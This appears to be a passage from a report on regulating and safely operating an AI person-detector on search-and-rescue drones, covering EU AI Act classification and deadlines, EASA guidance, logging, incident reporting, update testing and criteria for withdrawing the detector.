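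Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for them, and systems for emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, say that first response services may include search and rescue organisations.

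The nearest example in the draft is a system that shows an on-site commander where casualties are and how warm they are, using data from responders, robots and drones. The European Commission places it within point 5(d) but exempts it, because it only organises existing facts and doesn't rank the casualties.

A person detector is harder to classify, since it has to infer that a few pixels are a person. The exemption probably applies if the detector only marks pictures for a volunteer to check, but it would probably be high-risk if it ranked areas to search or recommended where to send a team. Adding a human reviewer is not enough on its own to qualify for the exemption. The Commission classifies a wildfire tool that makes clear recommendations about where to send staff as high-risk, even though people still make the decisions.

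Smoke alerts fall within point 5(d) only if the developer specifically intends the system to decide when or where to send crews. Damage mapping isn't among the draft's examples for this point, but by the same reasoning, a map used to set the order in which teams search collapsed buildings would probably be high-risk, while one used to guide later deliveries of building materials would fall outside point 5(d). A map used to decide which households receive public aid might instead fall under point 5(a), which covers eligibility for essential public assistance.

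These classifications could change. The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that there is no formal timetable.

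The service has some time to prepare. The deadline for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems already in use by the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

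### Aviation guidance and technical standards

Aviation regulators are preparing separate requirements for AI that affects flight. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. On 3 June 2026, it published the proposed third issue of its AI guidance and opened it for ten weeks of comments. Both were still proposals when EASA (2026) described them to a conference of aviation authorities in September. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

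EASA's categories place the drone's two functions at different levels. A detector that helps a volunteer find people is Level 1, which covers assistance to human users. Automatic landing under a pilot's supervision is closer to Level 2, in which the system makes decisions or acts under human oversight. EASA warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, a realistic task and a way to take over.

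The agency also proposes that a tool may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A search detector would not meet this condition if volunteers checked only the pictures it marked, because leaving a picture unmarked is also an output. The proposal covers tools that approved aviation organisations use, so it may not apply to a rescue team's detector, but the condition is a sensible one for any service to adopt.

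The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys assessment methods, and part 2, a 2023 standard, covers formal methods such as network verification. Both help engineers choose and describe tests, but neither sets a limit on how many people a search drone may miss.

### Logs, incident reports and updates

After each flight, the service should save the pictures and everything else an investigator would need to tell an attack from an ordinary miss. That includes scores below the reporting threshold, the light and navigation readings, and the volunteers' decisions. At about 10 megabytes each, 2,600 pictures take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

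Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That could be too short for a mountain search, since the one on Monviso lasted nearly a year. A service should keep its records at least until it has found the person and reviewed the search.

Such a review should start when someone is found on ground that the drone had already covered. If the person is visible in the saved pictures, the team can check whether the detector gave them a low score or none at all. One miss does not prove a fault if the claim allows for a miss rate of 30%. A strange pattern, an unexplained hot spot or a file that differs from the original would justify a report to the manufacturer and to other teams with the same equipment. Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident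 to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody died.

AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update to the component. The service should also rerun its recall tests in every condition, because improving recall in one can reduce it in another. For example, when Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained detectors on dark pictures, performance in other conditions fell by an amount that varied with the type of detector.

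Comparing the old and new models on the same pictures is more informative than comparing their averages. If the old model found 231 of 300 people and the new one finds 240, the new model could be finding 20 people the old one missed while missing 11 the old one found. If most of those 11 are lying in shade, the update has introduced a hazard that the higher average doesn't show. The red team also has to design new patterns for the new model, because an old pattern may fail only because it was too specific to the old model.

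### When to withdraw the detector

If a service waits for an accident before deciding what would make it stop using the drone, it will decide under pressure. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, attaches safety performance indicators to individual parts of a safety case, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). If an indicator crosses its limit, the service knows which claim is in doubt.

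To check recall, the service could hide 50 volunteers and dummies over a season's training flights and suspend the detector if it marks 30 or fewer of them. A detector that still found 77% of people would fail this check by chance about once in 190 seasons. One whose recall had fallen to 50% would fail it 94% of the time. The service would have to spread the targets over many flights, because otherwise a single foggy afternoon could decide the result.

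Some events should lead to suspension even if they happen only once, including a landing that endangers somebody, a model update that nobody in the service approved, and a repeatable attack that hides a person from both the software and the volunteers. The safety case should name the person who can order the suspension without the supplier's agreement.

Withdrawal can be partial. If the colour camera's detector fails after an update, the service can return to the previous version or use the drone only for live video. If automatic landing fails, the pilot can land by hand and the service can keep using the drone to search. Before restoring a function, the service should identify the cause of the failure, repeat the tests for the affected claim and have someone outside the development team approve the result.
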